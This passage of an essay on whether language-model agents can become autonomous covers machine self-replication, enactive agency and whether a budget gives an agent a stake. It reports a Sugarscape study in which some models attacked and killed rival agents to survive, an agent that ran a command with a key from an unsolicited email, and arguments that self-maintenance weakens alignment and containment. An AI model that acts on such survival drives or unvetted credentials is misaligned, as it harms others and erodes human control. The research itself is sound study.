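The boundary could also be drawn much more widely. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrialized nation as a growing, self-replicating "organism" of people and machines in symbiosis. Power stations supply chip factories, chips control power stations, technicians repair both, and farms and hospitals keep the technicians alive. A single nation would still need imports, but a large enough group of nations would make nearly everything it depended on, including servers.

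Strict closure probably excludes this collective because many of its links are indirect, as they were for the car factory and its suppliers. If we allow indirect links, the collective might be closed, but that would not make every member autonomous, just as the closure of a human body does not make its liver autonomous.

In El-Hani and colleagues' terms, the relationship is uneven because agents depend on power stations, chip factories and technicians but do little to sustain them. Power stations and chip factories would keep running if every OpenClaw agent stopped tonight, but the agents would eventually stop if the people who run those places stopped work. AI systems that repair training software already make the relationship slightly less one-sided, and systems that ran a power grid would make it much less so. At present, a typical personal agent is closer to a product of the collective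 than to a part that maintains it.

Researchers who study symbiosis also distinguish collectives by how tightly they bind their members. Bich contrasts ecosystems and ant nests, in which organisms control one another's external conditions, with the partnership between soil fungi and plants. The fungi grow into cells in the plant's roots, where both partners regulate the surface through which they exchange nutrients. An economy mostly resembles an ecosystem, since a power company affects the temperature of a worker's house but does not regulate the worker's cells. The host's owner controls an agent much more deeply, since it can pause the agent, edit its memory or delete it, but the agent has no comparable control over the owner.

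Some biologists think that human society could become an individual in its own right. *Human societal development* traces the idea to the philosopher Herbert Spencer and notes that several scientists have revived it since the mid-1990s. They compare society to an ant colony, which is arguably a single individual whose ants are like mobile cells. But each ant still has a body that maintains itself. As Bich points out, organisms can keep their own closure while they join a larger closed system. In a human–machine collective, the people would have self-maintaining bodies but the agents would not.

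Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers a closer union between people and AI devices. Natural selection could act on human–AI pairs as units if children inherited the interactions that affected their parents' survival and reproduction. Children already inherit their parents' genes, so Rainey says it would be enough to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to their children's devices.

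Someone still has to make those devices. Rainey's pairs would be individuals in the evolutionary sense. El-Hani and colleagues distinguish this from the physiological sense, which closure is meant to capture. So a person and an assistant could evolve as a unit even though only the person maintained a body. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even a pair with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organization to count as one mind.

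### A factory that makes its own parts

To maintain themselves, the machines would have to take over the work people now do in mines, factories and data centres. Von Neumann imagined a physical version of his self-reproducing machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one its instructions call for and throws it back if it isn't.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA-sponsored team in California tried to design a factory that could work without a supply of ready-made parts. They imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would mine the soil and pave the site, and other machines would extract chemical elements, turn them into parts and assemble them. Solar cells on the roof would supply the power, and mobile robots would do the repairs. The seed was supposed to make its own weight in new components in a year.

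Freitas and Zachary (1981) say that a self-replicating lunar factory has to provide its own matter, energy and information. It can draw freely on sunlight and soil, but it lacks information closure if people on Earth direct its robots, even if it makes all its own parts.

Closing the gaps can open new ones, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with P kinds of part, and making each kind requires r further kinds on average. If r is below 1, the total is

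P + rP + r²P + … = P/(1 − r).

For a design with 1,000 kinds of part, the total would be 2,000 if r were 0.5 and 10,000 if r were 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary argue that the list for industry as a whole must end, since the machines that make all other machines are a subset of all machines. But people run that industry, and the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

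The team also estimated whether lunar soil contained enough of each element. If a machine consists of a fraction O of some element, the soil contains a fraction I, and the factory recovers a fraction E of what is there, then each kilogram of machine requires

R = O/(E × I)

kilograms of soil. They assumed that E was 0.93. A machine that was half iron would need only about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron, because lunar soil is 13.2% iron. If the machine also contained 1% copper, it would need about 750 kilograms of soil for the copper. The scarcest element, relative to need, therefore sets the total:

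| Assumed composition of the machines | Elements | Soil per kilogram of machine |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average non-fuel materials used in the US in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industrial materials in 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three could reach more than 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Reaching full closure would take far more soil, so the team thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth. They called these imports "vitamins".

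However, a percentage by mass is a poor guide to organizational closure, because a small missing part can stop the whole system. In the copper example, a factory that processed only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine would have about 1% of the copper it needed. If it had everything else, its closure by mass would still be 99%, but its motors might have no wiring unless the designers had replaced the copper with a common material such as aluminium.

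This matters particularly for agents, because Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics among the likely vitamins, along with ball bearings and precision instruments. Importing chips would be sensible for a lunar factory, since they are light and hard to make, but they are also the hardware that matters most to a language-model agent. A factory could be 95% closed and still import every chip its agents ran on. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore sets a stricter condition for self-replication, close to 100% closure of matter, energy and information, including all the tools that make the components.

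The factory would also have to work fast enough. Companies commonly plan to replace servers after roughly five years, though some parts fail much sooner and others last longer. If a data centre had 100,000 processors that lasted five years on average, its suppliers would have to make and install about 55 new ones a day to keep it the same size. An agent that could make one high-quality chip a month would achieve what the NASA team called qualitative closure, but fall far short on quantity and speed.

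Parts of this production became automatic long ago. Freitas and Zachary report that Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant in which robots would build other robots, with only 100 supervisors. They expected this kind of automation to reinforce itself, since cheaper robots would make further automation cheaper. Modern chip factories are also highly automated, but people still maintain them, and their equipment and materials come from many specialized companies. Nobody has built a factory that makes all of its own parts, including its chips, without people.

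### In principle, or only for now

The NASA team found no logical obstacle to complete closure. Von Neumann had proved that a machine in an abstract grid could build a copy of itself, and industry, with human help, already makes every kind of machine it uses. The team thought full automation on Earth was almost certain in the long run but unlikely in the near term. These were engineering judgements from 1980, and the team called its design a rough proof of principle. Even so, its findings give good reason to doubt that step 2 of the dependence argument must always be true.

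Some theorists think the obstacle is more fundamental. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become them. It emphasizes that organisms use constraints to build further constraints. Software on a bought server does not build the hardware it runs on, but this reflects how people build computers today and does not show that machines could never make and repair one another.

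López-Díaz and Gershenson are more open to artificial systems. They say that running more computation on a passive physical substrate will not produce life-like agency, because the substrate has to help produce and repair the constraints that guide the computation. They call machines that partly produce their own organization "neomachines" and suggest that these could be biological, chemical or eventually artificial.

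López-Díaz and Gershenson's closest present examples are xenobots, small constructs that researchers build from living cells. Xenobots get much of their ability to organize themselves from those cells, so they are weak evidence that electronics could organize themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson also discuss polymer vesicles, made in 2025, that grow and reproduce without any living parts. They think the vesicles fall well short of agency, but the vesicles do show that artificial materials can help make more of the same structure.

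Present AI agents depend on human-run hardware, but this does not permanently rule out artificial autonomy. Greater intelligence would end the dependence only if it led to machines that mined, manufactured and repaired, and even then the result might not be an autonomous agent. In a self-maintaining lunar factory, the obvious candidate for autonomy is the whole factory. A language-model agent that scheduled the factory's repairs would be one part of it, though perhaps as important as a brain is to an animal.

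Automation would not give most agents even that role. If other companies' robots did every job in the chip factories and power stations, an Automaton would depend on those robots instead of people.

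## Whether self-maintenance gives an agent goals of its own

An Automaton has a goal in the everyday sense, because it works on the first instruction its creator types in. Enactive theorists, who study the mind as something that living bodies do, use a stricter standard, by which an agent has goals of its own only if things can be good or bad for the agent itself, apart from what its creator or users want. They generally think this depends on whether the agent keeps itself in existence.

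### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

Soto and Sonnenschein cite a remark by the eighteenth-century biologist Xavier Bichat that rocks and planets do not get ill. A planet can lose its atmosphere, but nothing about the planet requires it to have one. A bacterium's own chemistry maintains its membrane, and without the membrane the bacterium soon stops existing. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants.

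*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes norms of this kind as a product of autonomy, since an organism perceives what is relevant to maintaining itself. In a classical planning program, by contrast, people specify the conditions for success in advance and the program checks whether they hold.

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone allows only two outcomes, surviving and dying, so nothing can go better or worse for a system while it survives. To have finer norms, the system must also act to turn back when it drifts towards the point where it would fall apart. Di Paolo called this capacity adaptivity.

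### Three conditions for agency

Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built these ideas into a definition of agency in 2009. They reviewed definitions from robotics, software engineering, philosophy and psychology, and found a common core: a system does something by itself, according to some goals or norms. They then asked what each part of that phrase requires. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, restate the answer as three conditions, which are jointly sufficient and each necessary:

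- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: this process of self-production determines what is good or bad for the system.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds the membrane and the reaction network inside it, and this makes some chemicals nutrients and others poisons. The bacterium then changes its own movement to reach the nutrients.

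Interactional asymmetry excludes helpful events that the system did not bring about. A nurse's treatment serves a hospital patient's needs, but the patient is not the one acting. Similarly, a person acts when they reach for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes them into it.

The conditions also build on one another. A system's norms must come from its self-production, and its actions must follow those norms, so a system that does not sustain itself cannot fully meet either of the other conditions, however independently it behaves.

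### From a language model to an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the conditions to ChatGPT-like models in a 2024 preprint, which the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* published in 2025. They concluded that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition. They also considered models with additions such as memory, planning and tools, but not agents that have to pay their own running costs.

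| Condition | A language model, according to Barandiaran and Almendros | An agent with memory, self-written code and a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Fails, because people make and maintain it and its activity leaves it unchanged | Improves, because the agent writes some of the files that shape it |
| Normativity | Fails, because its standards come from training objectives that people chose | Depends on whether running out of money is bad for the agent |
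| Interactional asymmetry | Partly fails, because it responds to prompts | Improves most, because the agent can schedule its own sessions and rewrite its instructions |

Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it is hard to say what the individual would be in a language model. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever it computes. They compare the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. An agent that keeps notes has a better candidate for an individual, because the notes accumulate over time and affect what it does.

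Masumori and colleagues tested whether OpenLife's six agents had become distinguishable. They took text that the agents had produced without an incoming message and converted it into lists of numbers representing its content. They then measured how well the agents' texts separated, using a silhouette score. If a is a text's average distance from the same agent's other texts, and b its average distance from those of the nearest other agent, the score is

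s = (b − a)/max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the agents' texts form separate groups, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May, and stayed well above its starting level through June. The average for the agents' Discord messages stayed near 0.

This suggests that the agents developed different concerns, but it is weak evidence of individuality in the enactive sense. One agent composed music and another made animations from text characters, so their writing would differ in topic. Such a measure would also distinguish the customer records of two shops, though neither set of records produces or sustains itself.

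The case for asymmetry is stronger. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as rolling downhill from its prompt, but accept that an agent can partly reshape the slope by feeding its output back in. OpenLife's agents went further once they could control how often they woke. The researchers built the timer, but an agent that changes its waking interval is partly the source of its next session, much as a person who sets an alarm is partly responsible for waking up. Whether this counts as full asymmetry depends on whose norms the agent follows when it changes the interval.

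Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a model lacks norms because it does not notice its mistakes until someone asks. That argument is weaker now that agents routinely run tests and correct their own code, as Xie's Dalek did after two failed attempts. Their other argument, that nothing is at risk for the model, is harder to answer, and it is the one a budget is supposed to address.

### Whether a budget gives an agent something to lose

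OpenLife's agents die when their budget runs out, which Masumori and colleagues write makes persistence "normative". The budget does produce something like adaptivity, since the agents could save money by waking less often, much as an Automaton saves money by switching to a cheaper model.

In 2014 Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert distinguished between establishing a norm and following one. An Automaton that economizes is following a norm that its developers established when they decided what would happen when its balance reached zero. They also wrote the rule for switching models. OpenLife's researchers changed its norm by giving the agents an allowance, which showed that the norm was the researchers' own. By contrast, people cannot decide that a starving bacterium no longer needs food, even though they can feed it.

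A defender could say that a real bill differs from a rule in a game because a hosting company will stop serving an agent that cannot pay, whatever the agent's designer intended. But people also live under financial rules that others made, and eviction is bad for a tenant because it makes it harder to meet needs the tenant already has, such as warmth and sleep. An unpaid bill would similarly have to harm something the agent already needs.

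It is hard to say what an agent could lose when adding money restarts it intact, as it does after Deep Rest in iLands. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) calls a condition like this partial precariousness, meaning that a need or a risk of elimination affects what the system does but does not determine whether the same individual continues to exist.

Being able to restart does not by itself rule out having a stake, because some animals can restart too. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, almost completely stop its metabolism for years and revive when it gets wet. It still has needs while it is active, because its proteins and membranes wear out and only its own chemistry replaces them. An active agent's files do not wear out in this way.

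A designer could make the loss permanent by having the program erase the agent's memory and keys when the balance reached zero, provided nobody had a copy. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an agent with direct experience of irreversible outcomes would become cautious about drastic decisions, so permanent loss might well affect the agent's behaviour.

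It is unclear whether the prospect of permanently losing its memory would give an agent a stake in its own survival. Imagine a thermostat with a small explosive that goes off if the room falls below 15°C. The thermostat prevents its own permanent destruction by switching on the heating, yet few people would say that warmth had become good for it. Its survival depends on what it does, but it makes and repairs no part of itself. The agent has a somewhat better claim to a stake, because it wrote the memory it would lose.

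Unlike a thermostat, which cannot understand what will happen to it, an agent can describe its own deletion and plan to avoid it. A defender might argue that this difference gives the agent goals of its own, but those goals would then depend on what the model can represent rather than on self-maintenance. A model can represent its own deletion just as well when nothing threatens it.

### Survival behaviour in a simulated world

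Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in such a situation by adapting Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple artificial people gather resources on a grid. Each agent had a supply of energy. It used two units to move, one to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 when it found an energy source.

The agents were not told to survive, but they were told that an agent would die if its energy fell below zero and that they could "attack and kill" others to take their energy. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps.

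Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Each agent could last about 20 steps by staying still, and could survive longer by killing the other. They ran the trials with the standard prompt and with a version that added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing, standard prompt |
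|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not give the number of trials, but the percentages and the spread of the sharing figures are consistent with six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six with the game prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

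In another test, the agents had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but when they had to cross poison that the prompt described as deadly, they complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4o-mini complied in only half of the safe trials and a third of the poison trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time.

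An agent may refuse to cross for the sake of the task rather than its own survival, since it cannot collect the treasure if it dies on the way. The three models that always went ahead advanced about seven squares on average, roughly half as far as on the safe path, which suggests the poison stopped them.

Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", and suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt used the word "game" because its usual aggression was not merely a way of playing. But they also offer an explanation that doesn't require survival instincts. People often write about how they reason when facing hunger, danger and competition, and a model that learns to predict this writing learns to reason in the same way. On that explanation, GPT-4o responded to the standard prompt as it would to a story about two starving rivals, and attacked less when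 the word "game" made the prompt resemble a different kind of story.

The differences between models fit this explanation better than they fit a general drive to survive. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Fortune (2026) reported a later simulation in which agents running on GPT-5-mini lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival, while a group running on Gemini completed 15 days. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the agents formed goals or matched patterns.

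The experiment also shows that an agent can act to survive without having a stake in survival. The agents fought for a number in a simulation, but when one died, the program removed it from the grid while GPT-4o's weights stayed the same and OpenAI's service kept running. An OpenLife agent that saves money may likewise have nothing to lose. Conversely, an agent that neglects its survival may still have a stake in it, just as a smoker still needs healthy lungs.

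Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model's output "purpose-structured" because it takes its form from text that people wrote for their own purposes. The model can therefore produce a convincing plan for staying alive without needing to stay alive.

### Jaeger's argument and the replies

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, the theorist Johannes Jaeger argues that "AI agent" is a misnomer and lists three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves, while people provide an algorithm's objectives and the environment in which it runs. An organism's code and its physical parts are tightly integrated, while engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as separate as possible. Organisms also live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and the problem itself may be unclear, while an algorithm's world contains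 only well-defined data.

Jaeger's argument about goals rests mostly on self-manufacture. An organism's primary goal is to keep existing, and it has that goal because of the kind of thing it is. An algorithm's objectives come from a programmer or designer, so in Jaeger's view it always acts on behalf of someone else or does not act at all. Training on huge datasets only makes that outside source harder to see.

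The Sugarscape attacks are hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms always act on someone's behalf. GPT-4o was apparently not serving OpenAI or the researchers when it killed its neighbour. The tendency to attack probably came from text written by millions of people, none of whom had asked for it. Jaeger can still argue that a tendency that came from outside is not the agent's own goal, but that would not show that it serves anyone else.

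The contrast between large and small worlds has also weakened since 2023. Claude, for example, started with a vague problem and traced crashes in Anthropic's training jobs to a debugging setting. The argument from self-manufacture is unaffected, because an agent can solve harder problems without producing itself.

Other philosophers reply that a system can be an agent without making itself. Luciano Floridi calls language models "agency without intelligence" because, in his view, an agent only needs to be able to act without outside control. Barandiaran and Almendros find this too broad because it doesn't distinguish a system's actions from other things it causes. *Against Coercion* (2026) sets a stricter standard, arguing that widely accepted criteria for free agency can be stated in terms of how a system functions. On this view, any future AI that met those criteria would be a genuine agent,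 whatever its physical make-up.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, develop a functional account of agency that doesn't require life or consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on three things, and must also change them: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it is able to do, and its surroundings. Their example is a cat that has learned to enjoy pushing glasses off tables. They argue that current language models don't meet these conditions, but that models combined with long-term memory and tools for acting on the world might.

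This standard can lead to the opposite conclusion from the enactive one. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a single-celled organism regulates itself but is not an agent, because its responses depend on what kind of organism it is and not on what it has learned as an individual. An OpenLife agent that changed its strategy after failing to sell anything would come closer to being an agent than the single-celled organism, even though it produces far less of what it is made of.

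*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, even if someone else gave it all its goals. OpenLife's agents would not be autonomous by this definition, because the researchers can halt any of them. An Automaton would become autonomous if everyone, including its creator, gave up authority over it, even if it kept following its creator's first instruction.

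Software might satisfy these definitions of agency or autonomy, but the accounts do not show that anything matters to the agent itself. Someone could accept Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account and still think that no current agent would be worse off for being switched off. To answer Jaeger on Jaeger's own terms, a defender has to find something in software that sustains itself and generates norms by doing so.

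### Habits that keep one another going

An agent's own goals could most plausibly come from maintaining a network of habits. Barandiaran and Almendros extend self-production beyond metabolism. They think a person is also a network of habits, which form through activity and change the brain as they form. For example, they think someone who identifies as a philosopher wants to write a good paper to preserve that identity rather than to meet bodily needs.

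A woman who runs every morning goes to bed early so that she can run, and sleeping well makes the next run easier. If an injury stops her running for two months, she may start staying up late, which makes it harder to start running again. The two habits sustain each other and fade without practice, so they are precarious even when her body is in no danger. A late party is bad for this way of life, though it does her no physical harm.

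Egbert and Barandiaran explored this idea with a simulated robot in another 2014 paper. Whenever the robot went through a sequence of sensor readings and movements, its controller made that sequence more likely to recur. Under some conditions, this produced patterns of behaviour that sustained themselves through the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings. The robot had no metabolism, so the simulation shows, on a small scale, that a habit can sustain itself without one, but it does not show that the robot had goals.

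A language-model agent could form something similar in its files. In OpenLife, one process divides recent activity into actions and their outcomes, and the model judges in words how each action turned out. Another process revises a policy file, but only when the same lesson recurs across several episodes. The program puts the policy into later sessions, where it affects what the agent does and therefore what it learns next. This partly answers Soto and Sonnenschein's question about who would evaluate an AI's success. Here the agent's own model does, though people trained it.

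One episode shows how policies might come to support each other. An OpenLife agent called liv received an unsolicited email containing a key for an online service, and used the key to run a command before checking who had sent the email. The agents later began recording how far they trusted each contact and checking results instead of relying on claims. In principle, the checks keep the trust records accurate, and the agents can use the records to decide when to check.

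Some of an agent's memories also depend on use, as habits do. OpenClaw's nightly process, for example, favours entries that earlier searches have retrieved. But a rule in a policy file can stay there for years without affecting anything. The runner's habits depend on changes in her brain, whereas an agent's experience doesn't change its model's weights.

*Artificial Id* (2026) considers a design that would be closer to a habit. A learned drive, separate from the reasoning model, changes in response to the consequences of the agent's actions, and those changes carry over into later work. Authority and hard constraints stay outside the drive. Experience could strengthen or weaken it, but the architecture would still determine which consequences could shape it.

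### How to look for such a network in an agent

Researchers could test for mutual support by blocking one policy at a time. Let xᵢ be how often an agent acts on policy i when it has the opportunity, and let

Dᵢⱼ = xᵢ(normally) − xᵢ(with policy j blocked).

Suppose an agent checks 90% of unfamiliar senders. If researchers stop it from using its trust records, it checks only 50%. If they instead block a rule about writing style, it still checks 88%. The much larger drop in the first case would suggest that checking depends on the trust records in particular. The researchers would then have to show that the agent also stops keeping useful records when it can't check senders. If each policy in a group depended on another and supported another, the group would look like a closed set.

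A test of this kind would still be too easy to pass on its own. An agent could have one rule that tells it to preserve a second, and a second that tells it to preserve the first. If it obeyed both, each would support the other as the two self-reinstalling scripts did, and nobody would conclude that it had acquired goals. Three further tests would help to separate such a trick from a habit:

- Remove the situations in which the agent uses a policy. A habit should weaken with disuse, while a written rule may stay exactly as it was.
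- Give the same model blank files, and give the old files to a different model. If the behaviour returns without the files, it probably comes from the weights. If it moves with the files, the agent's history matters more.
- Make the behaviour expensive. An agent that gives up other things to continue a practice, although no instruction favours it, offers better evidence of a norm than one that continues because it costs nothing.

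Existing experiments provide only part of this evidence. Tallam's agent kept about two-thirds of its new decisiveness after its original description returned, so memory can sustain a way of behaving. Nachkov and colleagues' agent kept writing programs to recognize square numbers, but its training explains that task better than its history does. In OpenLife, uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music that nobody had assigned. This looks like a habit, but Masumori and colleagues did not test whether it would survive without uro's files or at a higher price, or whether other habits depended on it.

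Positive results on all these tests would give software its best claim to norms of its own. The norms would belong to a pattern of activity rather than to a program or a server, and a change could be bad for that pattern even if it deleted no files. A follower of Jaeger could still object that every undisputed example of such a pattern belongs to an organism. Unless they also explained why habits need a metabolism, their objection would rest only on the examples known so far.

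### Autonomy through enabling relations

Masumori and colleagues define life-like autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence, and treat it as a matter of degree. Their agents persist through "enabling relations" with budgets, online platforms, human overseers and other agents. An agent can therefore become more autonomous by helping to maintain these relations, and need not replace them with parts of its own.

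OpenLife's agents did work on some of these relations. To show that no person was secretly operating them, they adopted a proof of life that sami had designed. An agent had to pass an authentication gateway unaided, show it had run continuously on its own budget, and get signatures from established agents that recognized it. The agents signed digital fingerprints of one another's memories so that each could show it was the same agent as before.

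This approach also suits organisms, and it doesn't require an agent to make its own chips. It is less helpful for understanding goals. A refrigerator also persists through its relations with an owner and a power company, so enabling relations alone don't make anything matter to a system. Unlike the refrigerator, the agents acted to maintain some of their relations, but the researchers had first told them they were artificial life.

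Masumori and colleagues suggest understanding alignment as compatibility between the conditions that different parties need to persist, rather than as obedience. Masumori's separate 2026 paper calls this compatibility "embeddability". An agent that needs its users' money and its peers' recognition has a practical reason not to harm them. Masumori and colleagues had not seen the agents independently seek harmful escalation, seize resources or try to escape containment, but they acknowledge that people controlled the agents' resources and could halt the agents at any time.

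*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a similar dependence mathematically. Shocks sometimes damage AI lineages, and either people or the lineages themselves can repair the damage. Alignment puts a lineage at a disadvantage, so it lasts only if lineages continue to need human help and people direct that help accurately enough towards the aligned ones. When shocks are rare relative to the size of this disadvantage, alignment may last only if people choose almost perfectly which lineages to help, even if the lineages depend on them entirely.

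In that model, an AI's ability to restore itself can only make alignment harder to sustain. If the model applies to real agents, the abilities that help an agent maintain itself would also weaken the dependence that Masumori and colleagues hope will keep its goals compatible with ours.
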